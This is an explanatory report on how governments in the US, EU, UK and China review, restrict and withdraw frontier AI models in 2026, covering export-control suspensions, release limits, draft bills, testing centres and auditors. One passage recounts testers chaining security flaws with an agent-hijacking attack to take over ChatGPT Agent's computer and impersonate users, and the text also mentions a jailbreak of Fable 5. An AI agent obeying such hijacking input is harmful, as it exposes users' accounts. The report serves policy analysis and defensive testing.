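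Starting review earlier would give testers more time, but they would have to work with an unfinished model. A reasonable compromise is to run the slow studies on an early version and use the last week or two to repeat a few tests on the final one. This would not delay release, but companies would have to be willing to share models they are still training.

A longer review shortens defenders' head start on attackers, even when the reviewers use the time well. Under the American order, the banks and utilities that are supposed to get that head start have to wait for the agencies to finish. Open models have recently matched closed ones on hacking after about 4 to 7 months. If a closed model waits an extra month for review while open developers keep to their own schedules, defenders have only 3 to 6 months with it before attackers can download something similar. The extra month may be worth it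 if the agencies repair important systems in the meantime, but it is wasted if the model spends most of it in a queue.

The third complaint is about uncertainty, and the events of June support it. When OpenAI said "in the coming weeks", a hospital supplier planning to build on GPT-5.6 couldn't tell whether that meant two weeks or ten. News of the 9 July date came only the day before, for example in Moon's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* (2026). The wait was less than 15 days, but a fixed 30 days would have been easier to plan around, because the supplier could have signed contracts and scheduled staff. OpenAI accepted the limited launch but opposed making government previews a permanent requirement, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request*.

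The partner phase has the same problem. By July the companies' partner lists reportedly needed government approval (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*), so officials could affect how quickly a model spread even after their 30 days had run out. An end date for this phase would probably help planning more than a shorter review would.

A fixed deadline gives agencies a reason to use all the time allowed, and they can still find a serious flaw on day 29. They could then ask for a specific extension, such as ten more days, and tell the company why. The company would still have a date to give its customers.

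## What a government can do with the result

Suppose that on 20 April, government testers get past the filter on the imaginary company's model, which is due out in May. Their government might only tell the company what they found. It might press the company to fix the filter before release, limit the release to chosen users, or delay it. It might also block the release, or have the model withdrawn after people have started using it.

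Britain's institute can only advise. China can keep a chatbot from opening to the public, and the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model that is already on the market. The United States has no law written for blocking or restricting models, but in June 2026 its government had two of Anthropic's models taken offline and persuaded OpenAI to limit one of its models to selected customers.

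The table gives each government's position in early December 2026. The British column describes the UK AISI.

| Response | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fix before release | By persuasion | By persuasion | By persuasion | Regulator can hold up the filing until the company makes it |
| Limited release | By request, as with GPT-5.6 | No power | Only once the model is on the market | Invited users only until the filing is complete |
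| Delay | By request | No power | No power before release | Yes |
| Refusal | No general power; export controls can keep a model from foreigners | No power | No approval stage | Yes |
| Withdrawal after release | Export controls, used in June 2026 | No power | Article 93 of the AI Act | Regulator can suspend a service |

### Advice and repairs

Governments probably respond most often by advising the developer, though most of this advice stays private. OpenAI described one case in September 2025. The American centre, then called CAISI, had been testing ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. It found two security flaws that looked useless to an attacker on their own because the product had other protections. But when the testers combined them with an agent-hijacking attack, they could take control of the agent's computer about half the time and impersonate the user on websites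 the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

CAISI had early access to the product but did this work on the released version, so the fix came too late to protect the first customers. Its work with Anthropic also led to fixes.

Companies have strong reason to make repairs like these, since the flaws endanger their own customers and cost little to fix. Advice is less likely to work when testers find that the model is too good at hacking. A patch that removed this skill would also remove it for the security engineers who pay for it, and tighter filters make the product worse for them. If the company still wants to release the model, the government needs a legal power or some other leverage over the company.

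### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, according to the German broadcaster DW. Fable 5 went to the public and Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations. Three days later, the US government directed the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

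Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying. A company that sells accounts online doesn't normally know its customers' nationalities. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they now needed controls to determine their customers' nationalities.

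The directive did not specify the national security concerns, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It said its own tests had found only a few known bugs, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. The company called the affair a "misunderstanding". It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this directive did not meet that standard.

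The government didn't publish the directive or name the law behind it. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). That law lets the Commerce Department privately send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers. It had never used one so broadly, and nothing had previously restricted exports of these two models.

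American export rules already treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. This probably explains how an export directive could apply to engineers in San Francisco.

The restrictions ended in two stages. In a letter dated 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for what the company called a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not mention Fable 5. Benno Kass, a department spokesman, said the department had "worked diligently" to keep America in the lead while protecting its security. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

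Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the previous two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). The models came back with new guardrails and classifiers designed to block jailbreaks, according to the email security company Paubox. The risk intelligence firm RANE reported that Fable 5 would now fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging.

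The withdrawal ended with a fix that made the product somewhat worse for ordinary programmers. Outsiders can't judge whether it was worth it without a public description of the jailbreak. If Anthropic was right that other models had the same weakness, people could still exploit it in those models. But 19 days without Fable 5 may have been worth it if the government knew of something more serious.

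Officials also left it unclear why they had singled out Anthropic. The Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that this led some people to suspect that the government was targeting Anthropic. The Commerce Department could have addressed this suspicion by publishing guidance on the threat and what a company had to do to resolve it.

### Requests and approved customers

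The US government limited the release of GPT-5.6 without any known legal instrument. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to begin with vetted partners. OpenAI launched the model on those terms on 26 June, when Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks. OpenAI may also have had its own safety reasons for agreeing, since it had spent weeks looking for weaknesses in its safeguards.

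Reports in July suggested that the government's role had become more permanent. On 17 July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the Trump administration was deciding which companies and organisations could use new frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin explained the next day that the developers had previously chosen these users themselves. Anthropic had selected users of its Mythos models through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar initiative called Daybreak. Both companies' user lists now reportedly needed government approval through a programme called Gold Eagle.

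The White House said that participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Executive Order 14409 allows developers to "collaborate" with the government in selecting trusted partners. A company that collaborates can normally insist on its own choice, which it couldn't do if it needed approval. The evidence that companies need approval comes from two unnamed people, whose account the White House disputed.

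It is unclear how the arrangement developed after July. The government kept some influence until at least September, when Anthropic was coordinating with officials on foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.1.

Whoever controls these lists has considerable power. A bank that gets access to a model a month before a competitor can find and repair flaws in its software a month sooner. When officials leave an organisation off a list, the developer also loses that organisation's business. A developer choosing its own partners may favour big customers, while a government may favour political allies, and neither has to publish its reasons.

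### Does American review amount to licensing?

The United States does not formally license AI models. A developer can sell a new model without asking the federal government for permission, and the Congressional Research Service describes the executive order as stopping short of formal licensing or preclearance.

However, an is-informed letter imposes a licence requirement. If Just Security is right about the legal basis, the Commerce Department told a company that it needed a licence to serve foreigners just ten days after President Trump signed an order disclaiming licensing. The two actions are legally compatible because the disclaimer covers only section 3 of the order. The Congressional Research Service accordingly treats the suspension as a separate approach by the administration, and suggests that Congress consider how the suspension might affect companies' compliance with the order.

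In the summer of 2026, government permission came close to being a condition of release for the models best at hacking. The government approved the organisations that could resume using Mythos 5, and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff to expect it to approve each customer of GPT-5.6. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the approach the administration was already taking.

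Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra fit this description less well, because all three went on sale without a reported limited phase. Officials may have cleared them privately or had no objection. The real test would come if a company launched a powerful model against the government's wishes, but none is known to have tried since June.

The American arrangement is therefore best described as discretionary permission for a handful of models. It is in some ways harder on developers than licensing, because a company may not learn that it needs permission until it receives a letter three days after launch. A Chinese company knows in advance that it must file, which office receives the report, and roughly what officials will ask.

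Informal instructions now cover more than releases. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### What the European Commission can order

The Commission's strongest powers are in Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. The Act uses the word "request" for all of these, but the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

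If the imaginary company's model goes on sale in Europe in May and the Act's scientific panel warns about it in July, the AI Office can ask the company for documents. If the documents don't settle the matter, the office can evaluate the model. Before requesting any measure, the office may open a "structured dialogue", in which the company might offer to tighten its filter. The Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. If the company refuses to cooperate, the Commission can request that it take the model off the European market.

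Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine providers for withholding documents, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model.

A provider has more protection here than Anthropic had in June. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond before it imposes a fine. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A dangerous model could stay on sale for most of this process.

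The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026, but early cases would be hard to see. It can request documents or hold a structured dialogue in private, and a company that agrees to fix its model may never appear in a published decision.

Governments have used privacy law to get AI products withdrawn faster. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. It reopened the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on the privacy regulator's recommendation, and downloads resumed in April. Neither case concerned hacking or weapons. Like the American government in June, both regulators had no law written for frontier models, so they used an existing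 one.

### Refusal in China, advice in Britain

China's internet regulator can refuse a chatbot by not completing its filing. Companies usually seem to try again, as the Hangzhou company did after failing its first review. These refusals leave almost no public trace, so nobody outside the regulator can count how many products never launched.

The regulator can also act after launch. Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, authorities can order a provider to correct a violation, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The regulator can have foreign services blocked under Article 20 if they break Chinese rules.

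The UK AISI has no such powers. If its staff found on 20 April that the imaginary model could attack a hospital, they could tell the company, tell ministers and the health service, and eventually publish the finding. A minister who wanted to stop the launch would have to persuade the company, ask the American government to act, or find a British law written for another purpose. The warning would still be useful, because the health service could start repairing its systems whether or not the company listened.

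### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would establish in law the power to block a model. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests | Who could block a model | When the power would begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, 2 December) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary | Emergency orders almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months |
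| MONITOR Act (3 December) | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator, whose approval a release would need | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act (revised in November) | Independent verification organisations | The government, through the new regulator | Unclear |

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy wrote the SAFE AI Act. Because Maloy is a Republican, it is the only one of the three proposals with formal support from both parties. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would combine civil penalties with "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors also promise due process for companies.

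Under the draft, government evaluators would test a model before a company released it or used it internally, and the model would have to meet government safety standards. The regulator could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as effectively a power to ban fully automated AI research.

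They think the draft is the strongest of the three bills and that its biggest problem is the 18-month wait before most of it takes effect. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the wait would last until September 2028. At OpenAI's recent pace of a flagship model every 56 to 75 days, one company could release seven to ten flagships in that time. The emergency power would apply during the wait, but officials would have to use it without the standards and routine tests that are supposed to inform it.

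Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in a press release that Targeted News Service reprinted. The Act would create a true licensing system, in which a company could not release an advanced model until the regulator had approved it. Under a power to block, a company can release a model unless the regulator stops it. An overworked regulator will therefore let some dangerous models through if it only has a power to block, but will delay harmless ones if it has to license every release.

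In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that an earlier proposal for a release gate would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. It also questioned the reliance on private assessors, who would have to build their organisations from scratch. With only about five frontier developers, the government might do the testing faster and more independently itself. This argument favours the SAFE design over the other two, provided that Congress pays for the evaluators.

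The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original in July. The text published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as the release of a biological weapon. The bill covered developers that invest heavily in AI research, which the Office of Rep. Obernolte said would let smaller companies avoid most of the paperwork.

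One supporter of the July bill praised it as an alternative to separate rules in every state. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's November version instead sets a federal minimum that states can exceed, and adds a catastrophic-risk category for self-improving AI. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new version.

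Supporters of an earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, had already disagreed about state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance because it would have overridden so many state laws. California has since proposed its own emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. A federal minimum would allow both, but a developer might then face two governments with the power to stop the same model.

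The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. This leaves officials free to respond to dangers nobody foresaw when the rules were written, but makes it harder for companies to predict what could get a model blocked. In September, more than a dozen advocacy groups instead called for enforceable standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits, in a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

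A narrower bill from July deals only with emergencies. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain situations, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wants to prevent AI systems from causing "catastrophic harm".

None of these bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. The sponsors would have to introduce their bills again in the new Congress.

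### Quick decisions or written rules

Informal power lets a government act quickly. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5 came out, when a European official would have done little more than draft a request for documents. Those days would matter a great deal if a new model could help strangers attack power stations. Discretion also let the government adopt a partial solution in June, when it restored defenders' access to Mythos 5 before dealing with the public's access to Fable 5.

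But acting quickly is less useful if the government targets the wrong people. The directive targeted foreigners, though a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, the directive also cut off American hospitals and software companies that posed no threat. Written reasons might have revealed sooner that the directive did not match the threat.

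A company also has little chance of appeal. The 2018 export law exempts decisions under it from the usual rules on court review of federal agencies, so Anthropic would have had to argue mainly that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Ordinary litigation would probably also have been too slow. The Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and an appeals court upheld the designation only in September. By then, a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

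The government also benefits from predictability, because the American system depends on companies showing officials their models early and being frank about weaknesses. If a company expects an honest report of a jailbreak to lead to an unexplained shutdown, it has a reason to report less. Clear criteria for shutdowns and a known way to get a model restored would make companies less afraid to report.

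Written rules can still let the government act quickly. A statute could let the commerce secretary halt a model at once, require written reasons to the company within a few days, and end the order after two weeks unless an independent panel or a judge with security clearance extended it. For Fable 5, the two-week limit would have expired on 26 June, the day the government partly relented. The SAFE AI Act, which includes an emergency power and promises due process, could work similarly, but much depends on how long an order could last and who could review it.

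A statute can also limit a government's power to act. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to block the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic has had two models switched off by letter, so it has good reason to want a fair procedure, but it also has an interest in one that makes such letters harder to issue.

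## Independence, resources and what the public can check

When the US government let Claude Fable 5 back on sale in July 2026, it gave the public no description of the jailbreak that had worried officials and no evidence that the repair worked. Officials may well have been careful, but outsiders, including banks, hospitals and foreign governments, had no way to check and had to trust them.

Suppose that one new frontier model in ten has a dangerous hacking skill, and that a careful review detects the skill nine times in ten and never raises a false alarm. If this review finds nothing, the chance that the model has the skill drops from 10% to about 1%. If a hurried review that detects the skill only three times in ten finds nothing, the chance drops to about 7%. If officials announce good news whatever the testers find, the chance stays at 10%, but the public hears the same announcement in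 all three cases.

Published methods help outsiders tell these cases apart. CAISI's 21-page report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, for example, has appendices on the benchmarks, test setup and statistics, so another laboratory could repeat much of the work and look for mistakes. Published findings let readers see whether a reviewer ever reports bad news. Who the testers answer to also matters. A director who could lose the job within days has a reason to avoid awkward findings, and so does a tester who hopes to work for the company being reviewed next year.

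### The unpublished American framework

On 10 September 2026, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the August framework for reviewing covered frontier models.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported the allegation that the secrecy could hide manipulation and corruption. The lawsuit is not evidence of either. The government and the nonprofit reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

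The Act lets agencies withhold classified material and companies' trade secrets, and the framework could contain both. However, a judge can read withheld pages in private and decide whether an exemption applies, so someone outside the administration could check the reason for withholding the text even if the public never sees it.

On 3 August five Democratic senators also sent questions to six senior officials, in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). They asked which officials judge a model's risk, whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, and how a company can challenge a decision. They wanted to know how officials record the changes they request from a company, including informal requests backed by the prospect of export controls. Without such records, nobody could later establish whether a company changed a model for safety reasons or to please an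 official.

The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They argued that secrecy also has a commercial cost, because customers who can't predict when an American model might become unavailable may choose a Chinese one. They wrote that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension of Anthropic's models, though the rise may have had other causes.

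### The pause in public reports

In early June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the agencies carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies.

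Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement and accepted that foreign states might try to steal or sabotage American technology. But CAISI's published work helped other researchers and warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models, so he asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

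On 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, asked the commerce secretary to justify the decision to block the reports. Khanna also pointed out that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda, although the administration's own AI Action Plan calls for it to research this and publish as appropriate. The security argument hardly applies to these findings, since they would be of little use to criminals.

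The centre still published some work during the pause. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI came out in July, six weeks after the instruction. The Associated Press was therefore too broad when it wrote on 8 November, in its report on ABC News, that the centre had stopped publishing its research. On 24 November the centre issued its draft guidance on uplift studies.

The centre seems to have published no report on any of the American models released between June and November 2026. Public information was weak before the pause too, since the centre's detailed reports had mostly covered Chinese models since 2025. Companies' own documents don't fill the gap. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, notes that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may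 have found nothing or kept its findings out of the documents.

### What other governments publish

The UK AISI has the best publication record of the government testers. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, highlights the institute's July comparison of open and closed models. The institute reported the number of tasks and the gap in months between the two kinds of model. It also said it would test Kimi K3 the same way once the weights were public, so readers can later check whether it did.

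But the British record has gaps. The institute chooses which results to release and seldom reveals when it received a model. Many of its pre-launch findings first appear in the developer's system card, and the developer controls the rest of that document.

In the EU, companies send their full model reports to the AI Office in confidence. The code of practice asks them to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a risk. China's internet regulator publishes lists of the chatbots that have completed their filing, so users can check whether a chatbot went through the process, but it does not publish the test results. American customers have no official list of the models that CAISSI or the security agencies have reviewed.

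### What needs to stay secret

Some secrecy is necessary. If testers discover on 20 April that the imaginary company's model can enter a hospital network through a flaw in widely used software, publishing the full report that week would show criminals an unrepaired flaw and a model that can exploit it. By September the software maker should have fixed the flaw, and most of the report would be harmless. The test questions may need to stay secret for longer, so that developers can't train the next model on them. What the NSA knows about foreign hackers' tools may need to stay secret for decades.

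None of this is a reason to hide the model's name, the dates of the review, the number of tasks, whether testers had a version without safeguards, or whether the company fixed the problems the testers found. A government could publish these on the day of release and the detailed results a few months later. Researchers would have to wait for the details, but the public could see that a review took place and roughly how thorough it was.

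The official reason for the American pause also poorly explains its length. The Journal described it as a pause during the implementation of the executive order. The agencies finished the framework in August, but the reports had not resumed by early November, according to the Associated Press. Officials may have since found a further security reason, but they haven't given one publicly.

### A centre without a permanent director

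In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns took charge of CAISI. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Keeping a company's recent employees from judging its models is defensible, but a written conflict-of-interest rule would apply to former staff of every developer.

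Chris Fall took over and left in July after three months. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed the departure and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the centre's acting director. Khanna's letter says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that Fall was ousted, so it doesn't establish why Fall left. The centre still had no permanent head in early November.

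Meanwhile, the technical work went on. Transformer describes the centre's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and mentions Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment at OpenAI. The greater loss may have been influence. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June suspension, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer concludes that the tests had little effect on a decision that several of the president's advisers and business leaders were fighting over. (Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports a lot of AI safety research, so Transformer may be inclined to favour a stronger centre.)

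Britain has also changed its institute's director. In September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ as interim director, and a year later Henry de Zoete was in charge. The institute kept testing and publishing throughout, which suggests that a testing body can keep working through a change of director if its remit and budget stay stable.

### Reporting to the White House

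On 12 October 2026 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story, the commerce secretary had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

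The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former government officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked staff at the centre to report informally to a White House office. This account and the earlier one may describe the same change at different stages. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. An informal reporting line makes this harder to detect, because the organisation chart still shows the centre inside NIST. If a report on a dangerous model was never published, Congress might not know which official to ask. Cairncross would also have an unusual amount of control. He was among those who ordered the pause in reports, his office asked companies to withhold models from British testers, and he helps run the working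 group on the companies' safety accord.

Closeness to the White House could also help the centre. Others told the Associated Press that it could bring more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June partly support this view, since good tests achieve little if decision-makers don't use them. Britain's institute still publishes uncomfortable results about companies the government wants to attract, even though its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Physical or political distance from a head of government therefore probably matters less than whether testers can publish without asking permission.

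In August, the Commerce Department weakened its written protections against interference with scientific work. According to a letter of 23 September published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the department's scientific integrity policy used to include commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data, and provided for independent review of methods. The version of 19 August dropped both. NIST is part of the department, as a letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2026) notes. Both letters are mainly about census and economic statistics, and neither shows that anyone has interfered with an AI evaluation. But a tester at NIST's CAISI who was ordered to soften a report would now have fewer written protections to cite.

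### Money and staff

The Associated Press reports that the American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. Transformer puts American funding at about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. It puts British funding at almost six times as much, or a little under $90 million, which is fairly close to the figure implied by the Associated Press.

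Figures for the other bodies are less complete. Canada announced C$50 million over five years when it opened its institute in 2024. In 2022, Singapore put S$50 million into the research centre that later became its institute, but the money also paid for work on privacy and other subjects. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and economists, and the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with AI safety testing. The table converts these sums at late-2025 exchange rates.

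| Body | Money | Staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce centre (CAISSI) | $10 million a year, or $15 million in 2026 with the loan | Less than a third of the British number | Reports on Chinese models; guidance |
| US security agencies' review | Not public | Not public | None |
| UK AISI | About $80–90 million a year | More than three times the American centre's | Results on closed and open models; research |
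| EU AI Office | No separate total for testing; contracts of about $10 million | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work | Guidance; companies' full reports stay confidential |
| Canada | About $7 million a year | No comparable figure | Research |
| Japan | No comparable figure | About 30 in late 2025 | Guides; a test of GLM-5.3 |
| South Korea | No comparable figure | About 30 planned at launch | Research and evaluation methods |
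| Singapore | About $39 million in total, for a wider centre | No comparable figure | Guides; joint tests |

These bodies do different jobs, so the table can't be used to rank them by quality. It also understates American spending, because the NSA doesn't publish what it spends on reviewing models. That amount could easily exceed the Commerce centre's whole budget. CISA, another agency behind the classified benchmark, is in a weaker position. The Brennan Center reports that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and that the agency had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. The White House's latest budget proposal would cut its funding by another $700 million.

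Staff are probably a tighter limit than computing. At the UK AISI's estimate of $85 for a full run on a cyber range, a hundred runs cost $8,500. If one specialist costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million pays for 33 people and nothing else. Those 33 would have to cover hacking, biology, chemistry, agents, Chinese models and technical guidance, and several American developers may want a review in the same month.

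The centre may get more money, but probably not soon. On 25 June a House Science panel advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). According to Transformer, a House rule limited the bill to $20 million, whereas an earlier draft of broader legislation would have authorised $100 million. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The bill would, however, prevent a president from abolishing the centre by memo.

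The bill also calls for a study of whether to take the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War Department, partly because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth. That mission conflicts with the role of a body that may have to report that an American product is dangerous. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with classified weapons work, but moving the centre there wouldn't by itself make its reports more public.

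OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request is encouraging from a company the centre inspects, though OpenAI may also prefer a technical centre it already knows to several security agencies whose decisions it can't predict.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

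- internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
- a company team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The controls must address cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into systems in unintended ways. The accord is broader than the executive order in this respect. It also covers models during training, before any review tied to a launch date.

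The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Microsoft has a testing agreement with the Commerce Department but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but have no announced testing agreement with the department.

At first there were no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met with the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December each company has to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to convene the board committee by then.

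The auditors may therefore arrive a month before there are any minimum standards to audit. This could be useful if they help find gaps in the drafts, though they would then be checking rules they had helped write. They have no deadline for finishing an audit, and each company writes its own standards. In November the Associated Press noted that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

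The Federal Trade Commission could still enforce some of the promises, because it can act against companies that deceive their customers. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force. A company that advertised an independent audit and never arranged one would risk action by the commission, though the commission hasn't yet used this power to enforce the accord.

### What private auditors can and cannot replace

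Private auditors can supply much of the labour and skill that a small government centre lacks. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed which safeguards provided the protection, and METR's October study examined AI research inside Anthropic, which an ordinary pre-release review wouldn't cover. An auditor who stays all year can also track models that are never released to the public.

However, auditing a company's controls differs from testing its model. If the imaginary company's standard requires one week of hacking tests, an auditor can confirm that the company ran them for a week, but the company could pass even if a week was far too short. Government testers examine what the model can do, and they can run the same tests on several companies' models and compare the results.

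Auditors also lack a government's secret knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers, unless officials share it. They can't stop a launch, compel a company to hand over a model, or order a health service to repair its computers. They also may not be free to tell the public what they found, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October report showed.

Then there is the matter of who pays. An auditor who earns $5 million a year from the imaginary company, and hopes to earn it again next year, has a reason to phrase a bad finding gently. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) compares AI with cars, toys, aircraft and medicines, where buyers don't rely only on the manufacturer's own assessment. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. The company would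 still pay, but it couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work. (The Federation's plan for outside assessors of the NSA's benchmark is a separate proposal, for checking the government's own tests.)

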